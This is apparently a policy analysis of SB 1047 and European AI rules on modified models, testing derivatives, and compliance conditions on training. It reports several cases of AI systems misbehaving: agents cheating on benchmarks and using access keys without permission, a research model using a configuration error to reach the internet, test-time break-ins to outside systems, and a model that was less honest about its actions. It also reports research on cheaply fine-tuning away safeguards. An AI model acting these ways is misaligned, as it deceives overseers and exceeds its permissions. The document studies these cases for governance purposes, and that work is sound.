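Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. It needs no new data and little computing power, so under SB 1047 it is a modification unrelated to fine-tuning and the result is a derivative. If the two models came from different developers, the result is a derivative of both. The bill has no rule for dividing responsibility between them. Both developers may have been unable to test the combination, because the other's model may not have existed yet. A developer whose model did not materially contribute to the harm could rely on the exclusion for combinations with other software, which explicitly includes other models.

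When two models are merged, the European guidelines count the training of both towards the total. Two models trained with 6×10^24 operations each are below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the merged model, at 1.2×10^25, is above it. It is less clear whether the person who merges them has also crossed the one-third threshold, because averaging the models uses almost no computing power, but the second model's training adds as much as the first's.

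Compression is simpler to classify. A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, usually with a small loss of quality. SB 1047 treats it as a derivative, either as a modified copy or, if its capabilities have not changed, as an unmodified one. Methods that adjust the weights by running sample data through the model are an exception, because they fit the definition of fine-tuning and so raise the $10 million problem again. In Europe, an outsider who compresses a model falls far below the one-third threshold. The law can reasonably treat compression as minor for the person doing it, but the original developer should still plan for it, because a model that runs on a home computer has many more potential users.

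SB 1047 does not adequately address distilled models. A student model that starts with its own weights contains no copy of its teacher, so it is not a derivative, however much its training cost. It becomes a covered model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations and $100 million. This gap is more serious than the $10 million gap because the text cannot plausibly be read to count a student as a copy. The teacher's developer would still have owed reasonable care against harms that its model materially enabled, and a prosecutor could have argued that these included harms caused by the student. The maker of a student that was not itself a covered model would have had no duties under the bill.

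The European guidelines exclude the computing power used to train the teacher from the student's total. They include the computing power used to produce private training data, even for answers the company discards. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the company keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The total therefore reflects some of the effort behind distillation, but little of the ability the student inherits.

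Suppose next that a company builds an agent on a model it accesses through a paid interface. The company writes the instructions and connects the model to email and a bank account, but never changes the weights. Under SB 1047 the agent is a derivative because the company has combined the model with other software and given it tools. The original developer controls the model and can cut off access to it, but may not know what the agent is doing. The company does know, but would have had no duty to report an incident.

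European law handles this case better because it also regulates AI systems, the products that people build around models. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that uses a model through an interface and fine-tunes it only modestly, which has the duties of a system provider but not those of a model provider. Someone who adapts a system for a use that the Act defines as high-risk may become its provider. This is harder to judge for agents, whose intended purpose and risk level can be difficult to identify, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

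The most important case is a small fine-tune of an open-weight frontier model. For $50,000, someone can buy about 3.6×10^22 operations, or 0.036% of the compute used to train a model with 10^26 operations. That can be more than enough to remove the model's safeguards. The fine-tuned model would have fallen into SB 1047's gap, and the person who made it would have had no duties under the bill. SB 53 does not seem to treat that person as a frontier developer. The fine-tune uses about a thousandth of the compute threshold in the European guidelines, but that threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still find that removing the safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk.

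Computing power measures how much work went into a modification, but a dangerous modification may need very little. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers measuring the change in behaviour instead, by comparing the model's capabilities or individual answers before and after. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes a hybrid test to separate substantial modifications from insubstantial ones. Direct comparison would catch a fine-tune that removes safeguards with little compute, provided that the questions cover the dangerous subjects. But someone has to run the comparison, and a hobbyist can estimate the computing power used far more easily than a change in systemic risk. Compute is useful for quickly exempting the many people whose changes are trivial, as long as a regulator can set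 it aside when a small change has serious effects.

### Who should be responsible

The best reason to leave responsibility with the original developer is that before release only the developer has the model, so only it can test the model or decide to hold it back. The developer also chooses whether to give outsiders an interface or the weights, which largely determines what they can change. It knows far more than its users about how it trained the model, and it can test once for everyone. If 10,000 people fine-tuned a model and each had to spend $100,000 on safety tests, the total would be $1 billion, mostly for repeating the same work. In practice, most would give up or ignore the rule. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that regulating the original developer may appeal to policymakers who want to target those with the most powerful models.

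The objection is that the developer does not control what others do with published weights. If a biotechnology company fine-tunes a published model on its private virus data, the new risk comes from the data, and tests of the original model might not have revealed it. Holding the original developer responsible for everything later users add could also discourage companies from publishing weights, even for models that would do much more good than harm.

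Both arguments depend on what the original developer could have foreseen. The Commission justifies its one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The principle is sound, but the amount of computing power used is a poor measure of what a developer can foresee. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, and training it on a private database may take no more. Yet developers can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards, while they cannot foresee what the database contains.

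SB 1047's standard of reasonable care follows foreseeability more closely than its thresholds do. A developer would have had to guard against modifications a careful company would expect, and could have defended itself against claims over the rest. The people who made the modifications could still have been liable under other laws, including negligence and criminal law, which the bill left in force. New York's law explicitly allows a large developer to argue that another person caused the harm, while California's SB 53 does not spell this out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

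Under the original RAISE Act, a developer could also pass its duties to a new owner by transferring all its intellectual property rights in a model. An ordinary open-weight licence would not have had this effect, because the developer keeps its rights and only permits others to use the model. This is the right result, since otherwise a company could have escaped its duties by releasing the model under such a licence.

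The original developer should carry the main responsibility, but SB 1047 went too far in excusing everyone else. At the prices assumed here, a company could have spent $30 million on fine-tuning a model for virology without having to test the result. If such tests cost a hypothetical $500,000, they would add less than 2% to that budget. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests suitable duties for this company, such as testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting risks and incidents. These duties could apply to anyone who spends more than a few million dollars on fine-tuning, and to anyone who knowingly adds hazardous data, however little they spend. The original developer would keep all of its own duties.

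## Testing for what others may turn the model into

If the original developer is responsible for modifications it can foresee, its tests have to cover them. The California Legislature required this in elements (C) and (D) of the protocol, which extend the tests to derivatives and post-training modifications.

### Four premises

The argument for testing derivatives has four premises:

1. A test result applies only to the version tested.
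2. Modifying a model is cheap compared with training one.
3. A modification can remove safeguards or add capabilities.
4. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.

If all four are true, someone can cheaply turn a model that passed its tests into one that would fail them, and the developer can't undo it. Toh and Jain (2026) make this argument about open weights in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and add that nothing ensures anyone tests the derivatives before people use them.

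The first premise holds however the developer releases the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further scored above the company's estimate for human experts, which was about 20%. The zero showed that the refusals worked but did not measure what the model knew.

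Whether the second premise holds depends on the modification. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing power. Adding specialist knowledge can cost much more, because it requires good data as well as computing power. If the modifier works through the provider's interface, the provider can also inspect the data and refuse the customer.

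The third premise also applies to fine-tuning interfaces, because researchers have used them to remove safeguards. But unlike a developer that has released its model's weights, the provider of such an interface can notice and cut off a customer who does this, and it can keep its filters running around the modified copy.

The two kinds of access differ most on the fourth premise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Websites that host models can take the files down, but according to Bengio and colleagues this mostly stops casual users.

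The argument therefore holds for open-weight models, but its fourth premise is false for models offered only through an interface, unless someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. If customers can fine-tune the model through an interface, the developer should also test its filters on fine-tuned copies.

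### How well safeguards survive

The most systematic evidence on the removal of safeguards comes from *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026). They applied nine kinds of modification to each of 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially trained to resist tampering, and searched for the most effective settings for every combination. They scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliance and for specific, convincing answers. They counted a modification only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its ability poses little threat.

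Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one modification. Most of the special training made little difference. The best of the five resistant models had a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but it was much less capable, with a general score of about 0.18 instead of 0.45. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of modifications while leaving the model useful. Some defences did help against a deliberately weakened attack, in one case reducing the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

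Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though to a lesser extent. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes could weaken them unknowingly, so a developer has to plan for careless changes as well as malicious ones.

The scale is a limited measure of danger because a convincing answer can be wrong, and the scorer does not check whether anyone could cause harm by following it. Some models also scored high before anyone modified them, including one from Mistral at 0.64. The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. Preliminary runs on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar or higher scores, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

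Developers should be wary of their own results here. Inventors of defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, the small adjustments to the weights that make up fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best of them last only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat this observation from an earlier version of Casper's paper.

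### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

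Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they produced one version of the model that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. They trained other versions to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

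In biology, the strongest version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on three of four internal tests and one point better on the fourth. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model at the time. In cybersecurity, the extra training helped little. No version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints, mostly because the models used their time poorly or stopped too early, which training on security problems does not fix. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company published it.

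This is the best public example of the test that element (D) required, but OpenAI tested its own model against levels it had set itself. The study lists several reasons it may have missed the worst case: the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and nobody tried giving the model the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. But Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those already were and probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added.

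The result is also likely to become outdated soon. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents on certain biology topics. They used texts and questions that are not very dangerous themselves as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

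The filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In the milder version, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter version removed all of them, 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. After 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the models still knew little of it. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid those other defences, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

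The whole attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost only $68 at $2 per chip per hour, and O'Brien and colleagues note that continuing longer would add little to the cost. They think data is the bigger obstacle. The collection of texts they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

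Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing documents, since the filtered models answered well when they were shown the relevant text. Another defence could block this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood supplied documents combined with further training. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who already has the documents can read them, though the model's explanations could help a beginner a lot.

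OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering is sensitive to how a developer does it. Halving is a weak form of filtering, since a model can still learn a fact from the documents that remain, so the result is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. They also report that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as rudeness, and that nobody knows yet how well it works where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as in cybersecurity. For SB 1047's purposes, filtering therefore looks more promising against weapons than against cyberattacks.

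### A testing procedure

SB 1047 left the design of the tests to the developer. A procedure that takes this evidence seriously could have six steps:

1. List the people who might plausibly modify the model, and give each a budget. The list might include a hobbyist with $500, a criminal group with $50,000 and a well-funded organisation with $5 million. OpenAI's upper limit is sensible, because anyone who can train a comparable model gains little from the release. The legal thresholds for derivatives should play no part, since a very cheap change can be the most dangerous one.

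2. Test the model with its safeguards on and off. The first result shows what an ordinary customer would get, and the second comes closer to what the model can do. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should base the decision on the second.

3. Build the versions that each modifier could afford, give them suitable tools such as web search, and test those. People who did not design the safeguards should do this work, because designers tend to overrate their own defences. The developer also has to guard these versions as closely as its most dangerous model, and delete them when it no longer needs them.

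4. Add a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. Better tools can improve results even if the underlying model stays the same. *AutoTrainess* (2026), for example, reports that AI agents fine-tuned other models consistently better when they had tools designed for the job.

5. Write down, before testing, the result that forbids release. Open weights and an interface need separate limits because the developer keeps some control over the second.

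6. Test again when methods improve, such as when a new technique raises the score of a similar model by more than half the margin. For published weights this comes too late to withdraw the model, but the developer can warn the authorities and hold back its next one.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new model. It has a 400-question test of practical laboratory skills, and the specialists it consults think that a model scoring 60% would give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. A year after releasing its previous model, the company tested it again with newer methods and found that the score had risen by eight points. It therefore sets a margin of ten points, which puts the limit at 50%. All of these numbers are invented, as are the results:

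| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Planned release, safeguards on | 3% |
| Safeguards off | 36% |
| Fine-tuned for $500 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned for $50,000, with tools | 43% |
| Fine-tuned for $5 million, with tools | 52% |

The planned release passes easily, but the most expensive version exceeds the limit, so the company may not publish the weights.

With 400 questions, chance alone can move a score by about five points in either direction. A careful protocol would therefore require every version to score no higher than about 45%, so that the top of that range stays below 50%. The $50,000 version still passes this stricter rule.

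The outcome depends on the first step. If the company had assumed that nobody would spend more than $50,000, it would have published the model. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to assume that attackers have little money, so the protocol should require it to justify the list, ideally to somebody outside the company. The developer could also argue that few organisations with $5 million to spend want a biological weapon. That affects whether the risk is reasonable, but one such organisation may be enough, and the price of the same modification will probably fall.

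The company could still sell access through an interface that does not allow fine-tuning. It would first have to show that the 3% figure holds when skilled people try to get around the safeguards and when customers connect the model to their own tools.

### Models that modify models

Element (E), which covers models that help people make dangerous modifications or new models, is relevant to the list of modifiers. A $500 budget buys little today partly because most hobbyists don't know how to fine-tune a model well. If an AI agent can do the work for them, they only need to pay for computing power.

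*PostTrainBench* (2026) measures this skill. Agents received a base model, which has finished its main training but has not yet been turned into a useful assistant. They had ten hours on a single H100 chip to raise its score on a particular test. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that is $20 of computing power, not counting the cost of running the agent. Across four small base models and seven tests, the agents generally did worse than the versions fine-tuned by the models' makers, which averaged 51.1%. But they could beat the makers' version on a narrow task. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one model to 89% on a test of using software tools.

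In one run from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a newer agent using GPT-5.6 Sol came closer, raising a base model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. This closed about four-fifths of the gap, and the agent's version again did better than the official one at using tools. Someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one narrow ability, so these partial successes matter more than the averages suggest.

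These figures need some caution because they come from the researchers' own papers. TrainExplorer's developers ran GPT-5.6 Sol as a competitor to their own system, so they had little reason to get the most out of it. Some agents in PostTrainBench cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that somebody else had already fine-tuned, so a high score does not always reflect skill. Others found access keys and used them without permission, which is worrying in a system that modifies models. The experiments involved models with at most about 4 billion weights, so they do not show that an agent can build a frontier model. Companies also self-report how much of their research AI now leads, and those figures are harder to check because outsiders cannot see the work.

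Even so, a developer in 2026 has less excuse for skipping this test than OpenAI had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their study because they thought gpt-oss was far below High in that area. A developer could now give its model the fine-tuning job from the third step of the procedure, with harmless material, and compare the result with what human engineers achieve on the same budget. In the worked example, suppose the agent let a hobbyist reach 43% for $500. The model would still pass, but the margin would start to look small because far more people could produce the version that scores 43%.

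The wording of (E) has a gap, because SB 1047 defines a post-training modification as a change to a covered model or one of its derivatives. If an agent made a small, uncovered model dangerous, as these experiments suggest it might, (E) would not literally apply. The general duty of reasonable care might still apply, because a covered model would have helped cause the harm. Replacing "covered model" with "AI model" in this element would have been a simple fix.

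### The open-source objection

Supporters of open weights can object that all this is impossible, because nobody can test every version that strangers might make. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If a developer had to guarantee the safety of every derivative, it could never publish a capable model.

The losses would be considerable. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most researchers and small companies can study or adapt one only if somebody else publishes it. Bengio and colleagues mention that published models can be fine-tuned for minority languages and run locally to keep sensitive data private. Safety research would suffer too. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders study a model close to the frontier, and Hossain and colleagues could not have run their experiments without downloadable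 models. Open-weight developers would also be at a competitive disadvantage, because a rival that sells access through an interface could keep selling a model that they would not be allowed to publish.

The bill required only reasonable care against foreseeable modifications, which answers the charge that it demanded the impossible. OpenAI took roughly this kind of care in 2025 and then published its model. Such testing is affordable at this scale, since a worst-case test with a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million would add 1% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, the bill's minimum for an original model.

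Another defense of the bill, that it counts only added risk (the danger a release creates beyond what already exists), is only partly true. A developer could argue that its release did not materially enable a harm, because attackers would otherwise have used an equally capable model that was already public. But the exclusion for public information does not count other covered models as a source, so a court would have had to decide how far a rival's earlier release excused the developer.

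Added risk is also a poor standard on its own, because small increases accumulate. Suppose the best downloadable model, once fine-tuned, scores 49% on the test in the worked example, and each new release adds three points. The fourth release scores 61%, above the level the specialists considered dangerous, although every developer could say it had added very little. Wallace et al. and Bengio et al. both warn about this accumulation. A fixed limit like the one in the example prevents it.

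The objection is right in one important case, when a fine-tuned version exceeds the limit. No known defence can then reliably make the weights safe to publish, so the duty of reasonable care amounts to a ban on open-weight release. That seems justified when the harm is mass casualties, but the bill's defenders should openly acknowledge that it is a ban. A 2024 US government report, which Toh and Jain summarise, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government prepare to act if capabilities grew.

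Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. If that lag still holds, comparable downloadable models could appear between March and September 2027. A developer whose model fails the test can still give vetted researchers supervised access to it. For biological risks, the developer can also train a version on filtered data and test whether that version is safe to publish.

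## Compliance as a condition of training, operation, possession and access

Testing protects people only if the developer acts on the results. To ensure this, SB 1047 included a compliance condition that let developers train, operate or possess a model, or give outsiders access to it, only if they followed the protocol.

### What each verb covers

The word "train" extends the compliance condition to the months before a product exists. The bill's own preconditions had to be in place before a developer began "to initially train" a model, but the compliance condition also covers later rounds of training, such as the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an agent. It applies for as long as training continues, so a company that follows every security rule on the first day but drops one in the third week no longer meets the condition.

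"Operate" covers every time the developer runs the model, including in tests, although the bill's rules on internal use are lighter for tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. If a protocol requires monitors during tests of that kind, a developer that runs one without monitors is in breach even if nothing goes wrong.

"Possess" covers a model that nobody is running but that a thief could still copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and takes under half an hour to transfer at ten gigabits a second. If the rule didn't cover possession, a company could cancel a dangerous model and leave the files on a badly protected server. Companies have good reasons to keep such files. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but hoped to reuse its base model for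 further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Training also leaves behind many intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and the late ones can be nearly as capable as the finished model.

"Provide external access" covers a paid interface, a public download and a private copy for a single partner. The phrase adds most in the case of the private copy, because the bill's ban on risky releases applies to "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". A developer that gave its weights to one university for unpaid research could argue that this was none of those, but it would still have provided access to an outsider.

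The condition binds only the developer. Someone who steals or downloads the weights also possesses them but has no protocol to comply with. The California Legislature also exempted developers from their duties wherever those duties would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal government contract, so a military customer could have negotiated terms that released the developer from parts of its protocol.

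### Preconditions, condition and ban

SB 1047 had three rules about when a developer may go ahead, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The preconditions in section 22603(a), such as cybersecurity and a written protocol, must be in place before training starts. The state sets the same preconditions for everyone.

The compliance condition is part of the protocol, which the developer writes, so what the condition requires depends on the protocol's other provisions. If the protocol calls for an outside laboratory to test a model before release, the condition forbids releasing the model without that test.

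The state also sets the ban in section 22603(c), which prohibits releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban does not depend on whether the developer followed its protocol. A developer could follow its protocol perfectly and still break the ban, or breach its protocol without breaking the ban because the model is harmless.

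| Activity | Preconditions | Compliance condition | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Apply before it starts | Applies throughout | Does not apply |
| Running the model in reasonable tests | No separate ones | Applies | Does not apply |
| Using the model for other work | A risk assessment and safeguards, under section 22603(b) | Applies | Applies |
| Storing the weights | No separate ones, though security duties continue | Applies | Does not apply |
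| Commercial or public release | A risk assessment and safeguards, under section 22603(b) | Applies | Applies |

If a developer discovers during training that its model would pose an unreasonable risk, the ban stops it from selling the model or using it for everyday work, but it can keep the weights and continue training. This is reasonable because developers often make a model safer by training it further, and a ban on possession would force the developer to destroy the model while its staff were still working out what was wrong. But apart from the general duty of reasonable care, only a rule the developer had written itself could stop a dangerous training run already under way.

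That rule was legally binding because developers had to implement the protocol as written. This duty is in section 22603(a), which lists what a developer must do before training, so a developer might have argued that it ended once training began. That argument would be weak because the same list includes a yearly review of the protocol.

The Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, but could seek an injunction without showing either. For example, if a company left its weights unprotected, contrary to its protocol, and nobody had yet taken them, the state might have had no grounds for a fine, but it could have asked a court to order the company to secure them. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million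 if the compute cost $100 million.

The June 2024 version seems to have done the reverse. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described injunctions and shutdown orders as available only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but mentioned no such limit for fines. The final arrangement is better, because an injunction is most useful before anyone has come to harm. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a law expressly provides for an injunction and a public body shows that it will probably win, California courts also presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant rebuts this.

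### Why settle the rule in advance

The argument for a compliance condition is that a model can do harm before its release, some steps in its development cannot be undone, and the pressure to go ahead is greatest once the model is ready. The developer should therefore set the conditions for proceeding beforehand, in a way that makes them hard to abandon.

Harm before release is well documented. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and Google models happened during tests, and Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Sceptics can argue that none of these incidents came close to critical harm, and that better containment during tests would address the problem without a condition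 on all of training. This is largely right about pretraining, the first and longest stage, because the model is only learning to predict text and takes no actions. The case for a condition at that stage rests mostly on the risk of theft.

Theft and publication are also the clearest examples of steps that a developer can't undo. A developer can stop a training run and delete the files, provided that nobody has copied them. Waiting also does permanent harm, since a medicine that arrives a year late can't help the people who died in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of such benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he still wants companies to slow down. Irreversibility is a good argument for great caution about publishing weights and for a delay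 with a defined end, but a poor argument for stopping indefinitely.

Commercial pressure to release a model is greater after training than before it. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and will earn $300 million. Cancelling it before training gives up a profit of $200 million. Cancelling it afterwards gives up $300 million, because the training money has already been spent. The developer therefore gives up 50% more by cancelling after training, even though the model is no safer.

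One objection is that the developer knows most about the model when it is finished, which seems a strange time to stop the developer using its judgement. But a company can decide in advance how it will respond to each possible test result, and so still act on what the tests show. A second objection is that investors may not punish caution. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day in November 2026 when it announced a delay of at least six weeks, although one day's share price can move for many reasons.

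The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends rules under which, if a model has a certain capability, its developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on such a rule, because it requires no safeguards or delay until a model has the capability.

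The rule's effectiveness depends on its threshold. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) finds that companies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification, and that attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour have basic limits as evidence of its safety. A company bound to a bad threshold may release a dangerous model while believing it has met its obligations. This is the most serious objection to the scheme, and a good reason to let developers amend their protocols, as SB 1047 did.

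To stop a company from using this power to save a model that has just failed, a protocol can apply stricter rules immediately but looser rules only to models whose training has not yet begun. The company could still correct a bad threshold.

### When someone breaks the protocol

Suppose a protocol requires a test of hacking ability when a model has used half its planned training compute, and staff notice at 60% that nobody ran it. Under a strict reading, the company may not continue training until it has complied, which it can do by pausing and testing the latest checkpoint. If the run costs $100 million over 100 days, a three-day pause wastes at most $3 million of computing time, and less if the machines can be used for other work in the meantime.

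Stopping a training run is reasonable when the company has not carried out a test it promised, but excessive when a signature is late. If trivial breaches stopped the run, staff would soon learn to hide them. A sensible protocol specifies in advance how each kind of breach is handled. For example, a failure of containment or security stops the run immediately, while staff get 48 hours to correct paperwork.

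A pause can't fix some breaches. If a company trains its model on dangerous biology papers that its protocol excluded, pausing doesn't remove what the model has learned. The company can go back to a checkpoint from before the mistake, which costs $20 million if it loses 20 days of training at $1 million a day. Or it can keep the model and treat it as more dangerous than planned. The protocol should specify in advance which of the two the company will do, because the company will most want to amend the protocol after such a breach.

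A company may train a model lawfully and then break the protocol a year later, for example by cancelling a required security exercise. Requiring it to delete the weights would usually be a mistake, even though compliance is a condition of possession and a literal reading of that condition could require deletion. Deletion is irreversible, cuts off customers without warning, and destroys evidence, since nobody can replicate a test on a deleted model.

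The condition makes more sense as a duty to restore compliance and to lock the model away in the meantime. A protocol could require staff to move every copy to offline storage within 24 hours and bar anyone from running the model until the company has fixed the breach. Deletion is the right response when a model has dangerous abilities and the company cannot secure it. The June version of the bill expressly allowed the Attorney General to seek an order to delete a model and its weights. The final text did not mention deletion but let a court grant any other relief it considered appropriate, which might have included deletion.

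### When a rival releases first

If a company holds back a model that failed its own test and a competitor releases one with the same flaw, the compliance condition still applies unless the developer wrote an exception. One argument for an exception is that holding back protects fewer people if attackers can already use the competitor's model, and the careful company loses customers and influence to a careless one.

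But the company can rarely be sure that the other model is equally dangerous, and a second source of the same help still adds some risk. Also, if every company's rule lapses when one rival abandons its own, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Amodei similarly argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

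A company can't solve this alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A law removes much of this difficulty by binding competitors too, but only those it covers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves room only for short delays.

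### How voluntary conditions fared in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

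The change has some merit. A pledge that a company does not expect to keep misleads people who rely on it, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But the exception is very wide. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If that isn't a significant lead, the old pledge would now hardly ever apply.

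OpenAI stopped work several times that year. In August it paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra*. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

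OpenAI made a separate decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead more with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Giving up a finished model seems to count against the claim about commercial pressure, but only weakly, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI already had a strong product on sale. thezvi also notes that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A better test would be whether OpenAI would shelve a model that was excellent for customers but dangerous to other people.

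OpenAI went further on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. People normally use safety cases to decide whether to deploy a model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define them that way in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended them to decisions about development. OpenAI's proposal comes close to making compliance a condition of training, but the company still calls full safety cases an aspiration.

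The proposal is also narrow. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and to some it uses internally. Neither the guidelines nor the framework puts a condition on pretraining. One of the September guidelines comes close to a binding rule. OpenAI recommends an alert system that automatically pauses a run when monitors detect serious misbehaviour, so nobody has to make that decision as a deadline approaches.

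OpenAI's safety reviews between stages, in place by November, are looser. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. To meet SB 1047's requirement of objective rules, a protocol would have to specify when that review and oversight are required.

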